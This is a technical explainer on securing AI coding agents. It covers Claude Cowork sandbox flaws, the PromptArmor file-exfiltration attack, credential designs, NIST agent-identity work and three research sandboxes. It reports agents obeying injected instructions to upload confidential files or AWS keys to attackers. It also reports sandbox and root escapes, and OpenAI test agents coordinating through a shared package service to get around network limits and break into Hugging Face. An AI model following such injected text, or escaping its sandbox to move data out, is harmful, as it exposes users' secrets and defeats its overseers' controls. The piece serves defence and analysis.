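| Stop the guest loading kernel modules automatically | Keeps the flawed module out of the kernel | The same, unless the new flaw is also in an unloaded module |
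| Protect coworkd's files from session users | Removes the researchers' last step to root | The same |
| Share the whole disk read-only | Prevents changes to the Mac, but not theft of the key | Root can still read the key |
| Share only the connected folders | Leaves guest root with the project folder | Root still has only the project folder |

Sharing only the connected folders is the best of these fixes, and SOCRadar likewise considers the broad mount the most serious condition in the chain. Accomplish suggested a read-only mount as a fallback, but this would be much weaker because an attacker can steal a private key just by reading it. The host would also have to enforce the restriction, since root in the guest could change a setting that exists only there.

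A typical Cowork user is unlikely to be able to change most of the measures that The Next Web presents as settings local users can harden, because they concern the virtual machine that Anthropic supplies.

Administrators can restrict staff to connecting folders on a list of allowed folders. In its instructions for "Claude Desktop on third-party", an edition that also runs code in a local virtual machine, Anthropic says the application resolves symbolic links before checking a path against the list. It warns against listing a whole home folder, because that would include SSH keys and shell startup files. The list would keep Alice from connecting her home directory by mistake, but it would not have stopped SharedRoot, which used a share that was present regardless of which folders she connected.

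### Armadin's report on Windows

Three weeks before SharedRoot, the security company Armadin disclosed a different vulnerability in the Windows version, where a host service starts commands in the virtual machine for the Claude application. The service checked that the calling program had Anthropic's signature but did not check two values in the request. One was a flag for resuming earlier work. Setting it skipped the creation of a new unprivileged user for the command, so the command could run as any existing guest user, including root. The other value replaced the list of network domains the command was allowed to reach.

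The service checked its caller but not the target. It also accepted whatever identity the client stated, relying on each client to keep to its own session. Armadin got past the signature check by loading its own code into Anthropic's signed program. Armadin could then run commands as root in the virtual machine with no network restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

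Armadin reported this on 20 March. Four days later Anthropic replied that it did not qualify as a vulnerability, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the host. This is a good answer as far as Alice's files are concerned, since malicious code running on her computer under her account can read her key without using the virtual machine. Armadin's "escape" also went from one session into the rest of the guest, whereas SharedRoot went from the guest to the host.

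Anthropic's answer is weaker where a company relies on monitoring. Security software on the host can't see inside the virtual machine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so an intruder could work there unobserved and send data out. Administrators can export event logs, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Armadin recommends uninstalling Claude Desktop where nobody needs Cowork, since that also removes the service. Armadin sells simulated attacks, so it has some commercial interest in such findings, but an employer could reasonably regard an unmonitored virtual machine on every office computer as a risk.

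Accomplish did not establish whether SharedRoot also works on Windows.

### What moves when the code runs in the cloud

Cowork now runs new tasks on Anthropic's servers by default. On the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, the only tasks that still run on users' own computers are those they started there before 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that existing desktop deployments can also still run tasks locally.

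Each cloud session has its own temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Generated code that becomes root in the sandbox still has no mount of Alice's disk. The sandbox can't reach her home or office network, and its traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, so guest root can't change the proxy's rules. Tokens for connected services such as email never enter the sandbox.

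When Claude needs one of Alice's files, the request goes to the desktop application on her Mac, which checks it against the folders she has connected and the permissions she has set. This check is better placed than the one that failed in SharedRoot, because code in the sandbox can't alter it by becoming root. But the application can access far more than the project folder, and it has to refuse every request for the rest. If it wrongly accepted a request for the key, it would become a confused deputy. The session can reach her computer only while the application is open.

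Cloud execution also makes Anthropic responsible for keeping the data safe. Its servers process every local file that a session opens, and it has to separate Alice's sandbox from those of other customers. If organisations keep using Cowork in local mode because they can't let confidential files leave their computers, they remain exposed to any weakness that Anthropic has left in the local virtual machine.

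The *computer use* feature bypasses the folder boundary by design. It lets Claude click and type in applications on Alice's screen, and Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through the applications she approves. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but that protection doesn't cover computer use.

A remote sandbox doesn't make the contents of a connected folder trustworthy either. Anthropic tells users, "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." An instruction in Bob's notes can steer Claude as easily in the cloud as on the Mac, and the desktop application would save the resulting changes because Alice had connected the folder.

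## Credentials and approved services: data theft through permitted channels

Cowork's virtual machine limits which files generated code can read and which internet services it can contact. An attacker can steal data without breaking either limit if the code can read a valuable file and upload it to a permitted service. This happened in two tests in early 2026, one with Cowork and one with Claude Code.

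### The Files API theft

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes a way to steal files through Cowork. Cowork's egress filter lets code in the virtual machine contact only approved domains. Willison (2026), in a link post with the same title, explains that this restriction is meant to stop injected instructions from sending data to an attacker. Anthropic's API, through which programs use its models, was on the approved list because Cowork can't work without it. But the API also accepts file uploads, and it stores each file in the account that matches the request's *API key*, a secret string that identifies a customer.

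In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and gave Cowork a document disguised as instructions for analysing them. When the user asked Cowork to follow the document, hidden text in it led Claude to use the attacker's API key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file included parts of social security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything.

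Each permission involved was valid. The user had allowed Cowork to read the folder, and the attacker was entitled to upload files to their own account. The egress filter checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but this didn't help because the attacker had supplied a different credential.

Anthropic later described what appears to be the same attack, without naming PromptArmor. In Anthropic's account, the malicious file was already in the connected folder, whereas in PromptArmor's, the user uploads it. PromptArmor says the attack also works with other sources of text, so Bob could have put the document in the project folder he shares with Alice.

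The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records, though it considers that model more resistant to prompt injection. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either test took, so the results show that the theft was possible but not how often it would succeed.

PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger found the weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) instead traces the weakness to Claude Code in October 2025. In both accounts, Anthropic knew about the problem before it gave Cowork access to people's folders.

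Anthropic had advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it is unfair to expect ordinary users to spot prompt injection. The demonstration supports that view, since the user could not see the injected instructions and was never asked for approval.

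### Why allowing a destination allows everything it offers

Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. After the theft, it suggested treating each entry as a "capability grant", because guest code can use every function the domain offers. A rule that names only a domain also doesn't restrict whose account the code uses there.

Suppose Alice's egress filter allows a code-hosting site so that her plotting program can download a library. The site also accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so the program can publish her project data there under a stranger's account. A filter that checks only the domain name will allow the upload as well as the download.

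A filter has to examine the request itself to make that distinction. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. Cowork gives each virtual machine a token for its session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects an attacker's key even if the key is valid. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

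Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a request sent by Cowork with the attacker's key from any other request sent by the attacker. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic first responded by updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. The later fix restricts uploads, which is closer to the cause.

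The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so guest code that becomes root might be able to change or bypass it. Anthropic doesn't say whether anything outside the virtual machine repeats the check. This kind of check is safer in a proxy outside the sandbox, like the one in Cowork's cloud sessions.

The repair also covers only one service, so each additional domain needs its own rule about functions and accounts. Even a careful rule may not help when a request carries the user's own credential. If Alice connects her email to Cowork, an instruction in Bob's notes could lead Claude to send a project file from her address to an attacker. A rule that checks the service and account would allow this, because only the recipient would be wrong. PromptArmor considers such connections a major risk.

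This kind of theft is hard to find afterwards, because the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### The cloud-key exercise

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach an agent through its user. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step was to read the employee's AWS keys and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of those runs.

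The employee's account had permission to read the file that held the keys, so the kernel allowed Claude Code to read it too. Anthropic's defences in the model check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions, so there was nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way.

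The 24 successes measure how reliably Claude followed one prompt, not how often such emails deceive people. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The comparison with the exercise is rough because Anthropic doesn't name the model used in it. But the gap suggests that a low success rate on such a benchmark is a poor predictor of how often attacks succeed when they arrive through a trusted user.

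Anthropic names two defences that would have worked: a file boundary that kept the keys out of reach, and an egress filter that blocked the upload regardless of its purpose. The Files API theft shows that the filter is weaker, because an attacker with an account at an approved service could have had the keys sent there. A user who turns on Claude Code's sandbox with its default settings gets only the filter, so commands can still read credential files.

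A stolen cloud key can also do more damage than a stolen document, because the attacker can use it from another machine, long after the agent has stopped, to access whatever the employee could access in the cloud.

When Anthropic's staff discussed the exercise on their internal Slack, someone noticed that the working prompt was now in a place that other agents read. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so they could tell if an agent picked it up.

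### Four ways to give an agent access to a secret

Many useful tasks require a credential. The agent's operator can store it in a file, replace it with a limited token, or keep it in a program on the host that acts on the agent's requests. The table covers the case where guest code cannot break into the host program.

| How the operator supplies the secret | What guest code can do during the session | What it can take away |
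|---|---|---|
| A readable file | Anything the secret allows | The secret, usable until someone revokes it |
| A short-lived, scoped token | Anything within the token's scope | The token, usable until it expires |
| A host program that adds the secret to approved requests | Any request the program approves | Data from the replies |
| A host program that performs the operation itself | Any operation the program offers | Data from the results |

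Storing credentials in readable files is the easiest option to set up. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An ordinary API key doesn't prove who is using it, and it often gives access to everything the service offers. An agent may also find a forgotten key it wasn't meant to have and use it to get around a restriction.

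A scoped token, such as Cowork's session token, is valid only for certain operations and services. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copy, but it does little against guest code that misuses the token immediately, which only a narrow scope can limit.

Some systems also tie a token to a private key and require the sender to prove possession of that key with each request, so a copy of the token alone is useless. But if guest code can read the key, it can copy both. Even if a separate program holds the key and signs requests, guest code can still use the token through that program while the session lasts. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

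With the third method, guest code never receives the secret. Suppose Alice's plotting program needs data from a cloud storage service. It sends its request to a program on the host, which checks that the request is for the project's data, adds Alice's key and forwards it. Becoming root in the virtual machine doesn't reveal the key. But the plotting program can download all the project's data, and send it elsewhere if another route is open.

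The host program has to check the function and account each request uses, as well as the domain. If it approves a request to create a new key, the service will return a secret to the guest. The host program also has to remove any credential that guest code supplies. Otherwise an attacker's key could get through, as one did with Cowork's filter.

The fourth method gives guest code the least freedom. The host program might offer a single operation, such as publishing a plot on the project's website, and choose the service, account and credential itself. Project Navi, a company that responded to a NIST consultation on agent identity, proposed a related design for software development. It runs the untrusted agent, a broker and a privileged runner in separate containers, and prompts a person for informed consent.

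The host program can still become a confused deputy. If it accepts any file path, the plotting program could give it the path to Alice's private key, and the host program would publish the key. It should therefore accept only files that guest code was already allowed to read, and ideally only plots. An operation that runs any command the agent sends would be nearly as dangerous as giving the agent the secret. However, someone has to write and maintain each narrow operation.

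All four methods can fail if the agent asks Alice for a password and she types it in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to ask the user for more information during a task. According to NIST, the protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information, but an agent that obtained a password this way could impersonate the user.

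### Should an agent act as its user?

Running Alice's coding agent under her own user ID is convenient because it needs no new account and the agent immediately has the same permissions and limits as she does.

NIST objects that an agent using its user's credentials has far more access than most tasks need, and that its actions look like the user's. If project data disappears, no one can tell from the log whether the user or the agent deleted it. The user could be blamed for something they never intended, or could attribute their own actions to the agent. They may also have to replace their own credentials to cut off the agent.

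Giving the agent its own identity solves these problems, because an administrator can then limit its permissions, find its actions in the log and disable it separately. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) states that organisations "MUST" model agents as distinct identities, and proposes extending existing identity systems to do so. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from several government agencies makes a similar recommendation.

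But an agent with its own identity can have a combination of permissions that no single user has. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent that is allowed to read one of Bob's private folders because it does some work for him there. If Alice asks the agent to summarise a file in that folder, and the server checks only the agent's identity, the server will send the file. It is harder to decide what a user may see when an agent combines data from several sources. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a system could judge the sensitivity of the combined answer and whether the user may see it.

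Under the third option, each request identifies both the agent and the user it is working for. The server can then allow only what both of them may do:

allowed requests = requests the user may make ∩ requests the agent may make

The symbol ∩ means that a request has to be in both sets. If the shared agent may use the project folder and Bob's private folder, but not Alice's home directory, the three options give these results when Alice is the user:

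| Request | Agent acts as Alice | Agent acts as itself | Agent acts as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read Alice's private key | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read a file in Bob's private folder | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete project data because Bob's notes say so | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Acting as both is the best of the three options for a shared agent, because it blocks access to the key and Bob's file and records who was involved. NIST favours this approach and wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Anthropic has not settled the question for its products, but thinks the answer may be to blend the two identities.

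As the last row of the table shows, neither Kerberos nor EFS access points let the server check whether the user intended a request. NIST points to newer standards that could narrow this gap by describing the permitted transaction in more detail or by reducing the authority that passes from one agent to the next. These standards could stop an agent from deleting data during a task that only needs to read it. But if Alice asks the agent to clean up old data, the server still can't check whether the agent chose the right files.

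Ordinary Unix file permissions also can't directly express the combined rule, because the kernel checks one user ID for each file request. Alice can get close by running the agent under her own ID in a sandbox that contains only the project folder, but the agent's files will still appear to be hers. Kerberos's constrained delegation doesn't provide the rule either, because the file server applies only the user's permissions.

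### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for them. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed that it do this for AI agents, mainly by applying existing standards. The candidates include OAuth, which issues tokens with limited access to online services; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and a standard for access rules based on the attributes of users and data.

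The proposal focuses on agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. One of its questions about prompt injection is which controls would limit the harm after an injection succeeds. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors.

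*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a NIST post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access that an administrator can revoke. The system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter, and involve a person when the stakes are higher. It should keep the rules about what an agent may do separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, so that injected text can't expand its permissions.

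The principles would have helped in the cloud-key exercise if the agent's own identity had no access to the employee's keys. They apply less directly to the Files API theft, where the agent was allowed to read the file and the attacker supplied the credential for the upload. Preventing that theft requires a rule about where the agent may send the data and whose account it may use.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for organisations and consumers, then a practice guide with example systems. In mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as soliciting comments and called the project potential. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.

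The February proposal doesn't discuss Unix user IDs or permissions on shared files. Most of the standards it lists deal with programs and online services. An organisation that adopts them could therefore give each agent its own identity for cloud services and still run every agent under its user's ID on the file server.

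## Three research sandboxes for agents: Sandlock, SideKernel and Tracekit Box

Even when an agent has its own identity, a file server can't tell whether Alice wanted a particular change. Another approach is to confine the agent and check its work before it reaches anyone else. Three designs from 2026 differ in how much they check. *Sandlock* confines processes on Linux and can undo their file changes. *SideKernel* runs coding agents in small virtual machines on Macs. *Tracekit Box* also uses virtual machines, but lets data and finished work leave only through points the host controls and records.

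Suppose Alice asks an agent to correct a data file in the project folder and update the build script that produces the plots. Bob edits files in the same folder and runs the script on his own computer.

### Five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the language model as untrusted and enforce limits outside it, as an operating system does with a program. It sets out five principles:

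- Least privilege: the agent has only the access its task needs.
- Tamper resistance: the agent can't alter the components that enforce the rules.
- Complete mediation: every request passes a check, and no route avoids it.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data doesn't reach the wrong place, even through a permitted request.
- The human weak link: the design allows for people who misread prompts, misconfigure rules or write bugs.

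The paper examines eleven attacks on agents and finds that all of them broke the information-flow principle. It also applies the principles to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but used a shared service that supplied software packages to communicate with each other and get around the network restrictions. Storage that several sandboxes can write to, such as Alice's project folder, may therefore let agents escape their sandboxes.

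The principles explain past failures well, but the paper doesn't test a product built on them. It also concedes that nobody can yet reliably turn a user's request into an exact set of permissions.

### What each design trusts

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) assume that the code in the sandbox may be hostile. They trust the host's kernel, the program that runs the agent, and Sandlock's *supervisor*, a process outside the sandbox. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that Sandlock can fix in advance, such as which folders a command may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does. Kernel bugs are out of scope, and Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines for customers who may attack each other.

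According to the Sandlock paper, Sandlock refuses to run on Linux kernels older than 6.12 because they lack some of the protections it needs. The documentation for a later version (Sandlock, 2026) describes options to run on older kernels without those protections, so users should check whether their agent has these options enabled.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as the adversary and assumes it has full control inside its virtual machine. SideKernel is meant to protect the Mac and every file outside the shared folder, and to stop the agent from sending data out or attacking other machines. Prasakis accepts the risk to the shared folder, where the agent "may read, edit or destroy anything".

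*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) also assumes that the attacker controls everything in the virtual machine, including the guest kernel. It trusts the host, the person who approves requests, and a *signer*, which is a program on the host that applies a policy to each request and signs a record of its decision. The virtual machine has no network card, so commands, connections and file changes must all go through channels that the host serves.

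### From the agent's edit to the shared folder

When Alice starts SideKernel in the project folder, it mounts the live folder in the virtual machine through virtio-fs, with read and write access. Bob can access a new build script as soon as the agent saves it, so he could run a half-finished version.

Prasakis argues that an agent running directly on the Mac would have the same access, and that inconvenience keeps people from using sandboxes. In his informal survey, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were running them in a sandbox. A third of the 68 worked in security, so he expects the share among developers generally to be lower. His choice takes into account that people avoid inconvenient sandboxes, but it leaves individual file changes unchecked.

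Sandlock can give the agent a private copy. The supervisor intercepts file operations and sends writes to a separate directory. The agent sees its own version of any file it has changed and the original of every other file. Bob sees only the originals. When the command ends, Sandlock can merge the changes into the project folder, discard them, or keep them for inspection.

Alice has to arrange the review herself. An example in Sandlock's command-line documentation describes captured writes as "committed on success". With that setting, a harmful build script reaches the shared folder if the command that wrote it finishes normally. A dry run lists the files that would change but discards the changes, and a second run may produce different ones. Alice should instead have Sandlock keep the captured changes so that she can inspect those same files before merging them into the folder.

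Tracekit Box has a longer route with more checks:

1. The host copies the project into the virtual machine, leaving out Git's own folder and files that look like credentials.
2. The agent edits the copy.
3. When the job stops, the host saves a *patch*, a file that lists the changes. Alice can read it before deciding whether to apply it.
4. If she applies it, the host checks that Git interprets the patch in the same way as Tracekit Box, and prepares the new files in a scratch area.
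5. The signer decides on each file. If it refuses one, the host writes none of them.
6. The host checks whether any of the originals changed during these decisions, then writes the new files.

Of the three designs, Tracekit Box comes closest to complete mediation of file changes. Its signed record also shows which changes the agent made, information that the files' owner ID (UID 1001) doesn't provide. However, if a write fails midway through a patch, Tracekit Box reports which files it has already changed but cannot restore them.

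### When Bob edits the same files

Bob and the agent can overwrite each other's work in a live folder. In Prasakis's tests of SideKernel and four other sandboxes, programs in the virtual machine were not notified when a file changed on the Mac. The agent may therefore keep working from an old version of the data file.

An undo command doesn't solve this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that edits the live folder and saves the earlier contents of each file. If Bob has corrected the data file since the agent changed it, restoring the saved copy would erase his correction too. If he has already run the build script, undoing the agent's edit won't reverse what the script did. OpenDev's basic undo log also misses changes the agent makes through shell commands, so OpenDev takes separate Git snapshots to cover them.

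Private copies can also lose Bob's work. Wang and Zheng don't describe any check for changes to the original folder while a Sandlock command runs. Sandlock can also use BranchFS, a file system that Wang and Zheng designed for agents that try several solutions in parallel (*Fork, Explore, Commit*, 2026). Each attempt gets its own copy, and the parent folder becomes read-only. BranchFS keeps the first attempt that commits and invalidates the others.

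That rule works for competing attempts by one agent, but not for two colleagues. If Bob also worked through BranchFS, he would have to wait, or might no longer be able to commit his copy. If he edited the underlying files from another machine, BranchFS could not prevent the edit. BranchFS copies a whole file the first time the agent changes it, so merging the agent's copy of the data file would overwrite Bob's correction.

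A patch handles this better because Git normally refuses to apply a change if the lines around it no longer match, but keeps edits elsewhere in the file. Tracekit Box also checks for edits that Bob makes while the signer is deciding. But Ghosh's end-to-end tests didn't include a second person editing the project, so this protection needs testing before Alice relies on it.

Even a merge without conflicts can break the project. Suppose Bob renames a column in the data file while the agent writes a build script that uses the old name. Git may report no conflict if the agent's changes to the data file are on other lines. Alice should run the build on the merged files, inside a sandbox, before she puts them in the shared folder.

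### When a reviewer misses a harmful change

Suppose text in Bob's notes leads the agent to change the build script so that it copies private keys to another server. In any of the three sandboxes, the script can't read Alice's key unless she has given the agent access to it. But Bob may still run the merged script outside any sandbox, where it could copy his keys.

Tracekit Box asks for extra consent before it changes sensitive files such as automatic workflows, Git settings and editor tasks, but not ordinary build scripts. The signer's policy might still disallow a build script, but a policy decision doesn't mean that a person has read it. Tracekit Box also has a version for GitHub's automation service that applies changes without human review if the agent finishes successfully and the signer allows every file. Ghosh acknowledges that an intact signed record doesn't prove that the agent's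 work was correct or harmless.

An experiment with a similar design gives some idea of what review can catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them and shows the agent what each command did to the files. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so rejecting them was left to the user.

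The experiment shows that holding changes back gives the user a chance to prevent damage, but it doesn't show how often users would notice a problem. The agents also had no reason to hide the side effects, but an agent following an attacker's instructions might leave the harmful line in place.

Alice can rely less on review if she lets the agent change fewer files. If a task only requires changing the data file, she can set Sandlock to let the agent write only to that file. If the agent has to change the build script, she can treat the script as untrusted and keep running it in a sandbox, but she can't make Bob do the same.

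Harmful changes could also persist in SideKernel through a command inside the virtual machine that saves installed programs and settings for later sessions. Prasakis doesn't mention an approval step for this command. If there is none, a hijacked agent could save a harmful program that runs again when Alice opens a different project.

### Keys and data the agent has already read

A review can stop a file change, but it can't recover data that has already left the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these, 83 per cent involved overwriting or deleting files, and a private copy could have kept those changes from reaching the originals. The other 17 per cent were leaks of secrets, and they note that "a leaked credential cannot be unread". Public reports probably overrepresent visible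 damage such as deleted files, so leaks may be more common than these figures suggest.

Sandlock blocks access to Alice's home directory unless she allows it, so by default the agent can't read her private key. Wang and Zheng don't describe a way for the agent to use a secret without holding it. However, Sandlock lets Alice divide a job into stages with different permissions. One stage can read confidential data without network access, then pass its results to a second stage that has network access. The second stage gets only what the first passes on, but a hijacked first stage could pass on more than it should.

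Wang and Zheng also acknowledge that Sandlock can't reverse network requests. They suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the file changes, but they haven't built this.

SideKernel and Tracekit Box keep a secret on the host and add it to approved requests. SideKernel does this only for the user's Claude login. If the user first logs in inside the virtual machine, the login stays there briefly until SideKernel moves it to the Mac's keychain. Tracekit Box also works with other services. It gives the agent a placeholder, which the host replaces with the real key only in one part of a request and only for named services.

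Neither paper describes a defence against the Files API theft, in which the attacker supplied their own key. SideKernel has a switch that blocks internet access but always leaves Anthropic's API open, and Tracekit Box lets an operator allow it. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box controls which services an agent can contact, but not what the agent sends them.

### What the developers tested

The developers of all three designs evaluated their own systems, and measured different things:

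| Design | Performance | Security | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 5 ms of extra startup time; no measurable loss of Redis throughput | 10 of 10 checks of its rules passed | No attempts to escape |
| SideKernel | Not measured | Not measured; 19 of 23 usability features present | No formal security review |
| Tracekit Box | Only the total time for its test suite | 13 of 13 end-to-end checks passed; 9 flaws found by automated testing, all fixed | No test with an agent trying to escape |

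Wang and Zheng's figure of about 5 ms is the median overhead from 20 runs of a trivial command on one computer. The command took about 6 ms in total with Sandlock, and about 44 times as long with Docker. An agent that runs hundreds of short commands would benefit from this difference.

Their second test used Redis, a program that stores data in memory. Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without it. For read requests, the rates were 74,200 with Sandlock and 73,900 without it. The differences are about 0.4 per cent in opposite directions, which supports their claim that the effect was too small to measure.

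But the Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel enforces, so it doesn't show how much private copies slow a program. Private copies require the supervisor to intercept file operations, and Wang and Zheng give no separate figure for that. When the supervisor handled network messages, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The added delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, but a similar delay on each file operation could slow a build that opens thousands of files.

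Their ten security checks confirmed, for example, that Sandlock blocked access to a file outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted server. Such tests show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but not that they withstand someone trying to get around them.

SideKernel scored 19 out of 23, tying with Docker Sandboxes, a competing product, while the other three sandboxes scored 12. The score counts features, such as pasting images or blocking internet access, but does not measure whether an attacker could get past them. Prasakis developed SideKernel, wrote the tests and did the scoring, and names this as a source of bias.

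Tracekit Box has the best security evidence of the three. Its 13 checks ran on real virtual machines and included tests that it refused a forbidden network address and blocked a secret in the wrong part of a request. Ghosh also used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The most serious flaw found by fuzzing could have sent a real key to the wrong website.

Tracekit Box also doesn't yet use Firecracker's *jailer*, which limits the damage if guest code escapes from the virtual machine. In all of Ghosh's tests, the signer ran under the same user account as the program that controls the virtual machines. Another program running under that account could therefore forge records, although the agent could not. Ghosh mentions independent reviews before the release but doesn't say who carried them out.

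No one appears to have published an independent security test of the three designs. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares sandbox engines on properties such as attack surface and speed of security fixes. It also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to escape from containers with planted flaws. Ghosh plans a similar study for Tracekit Box, in which capable agents would try to extract data or a key.
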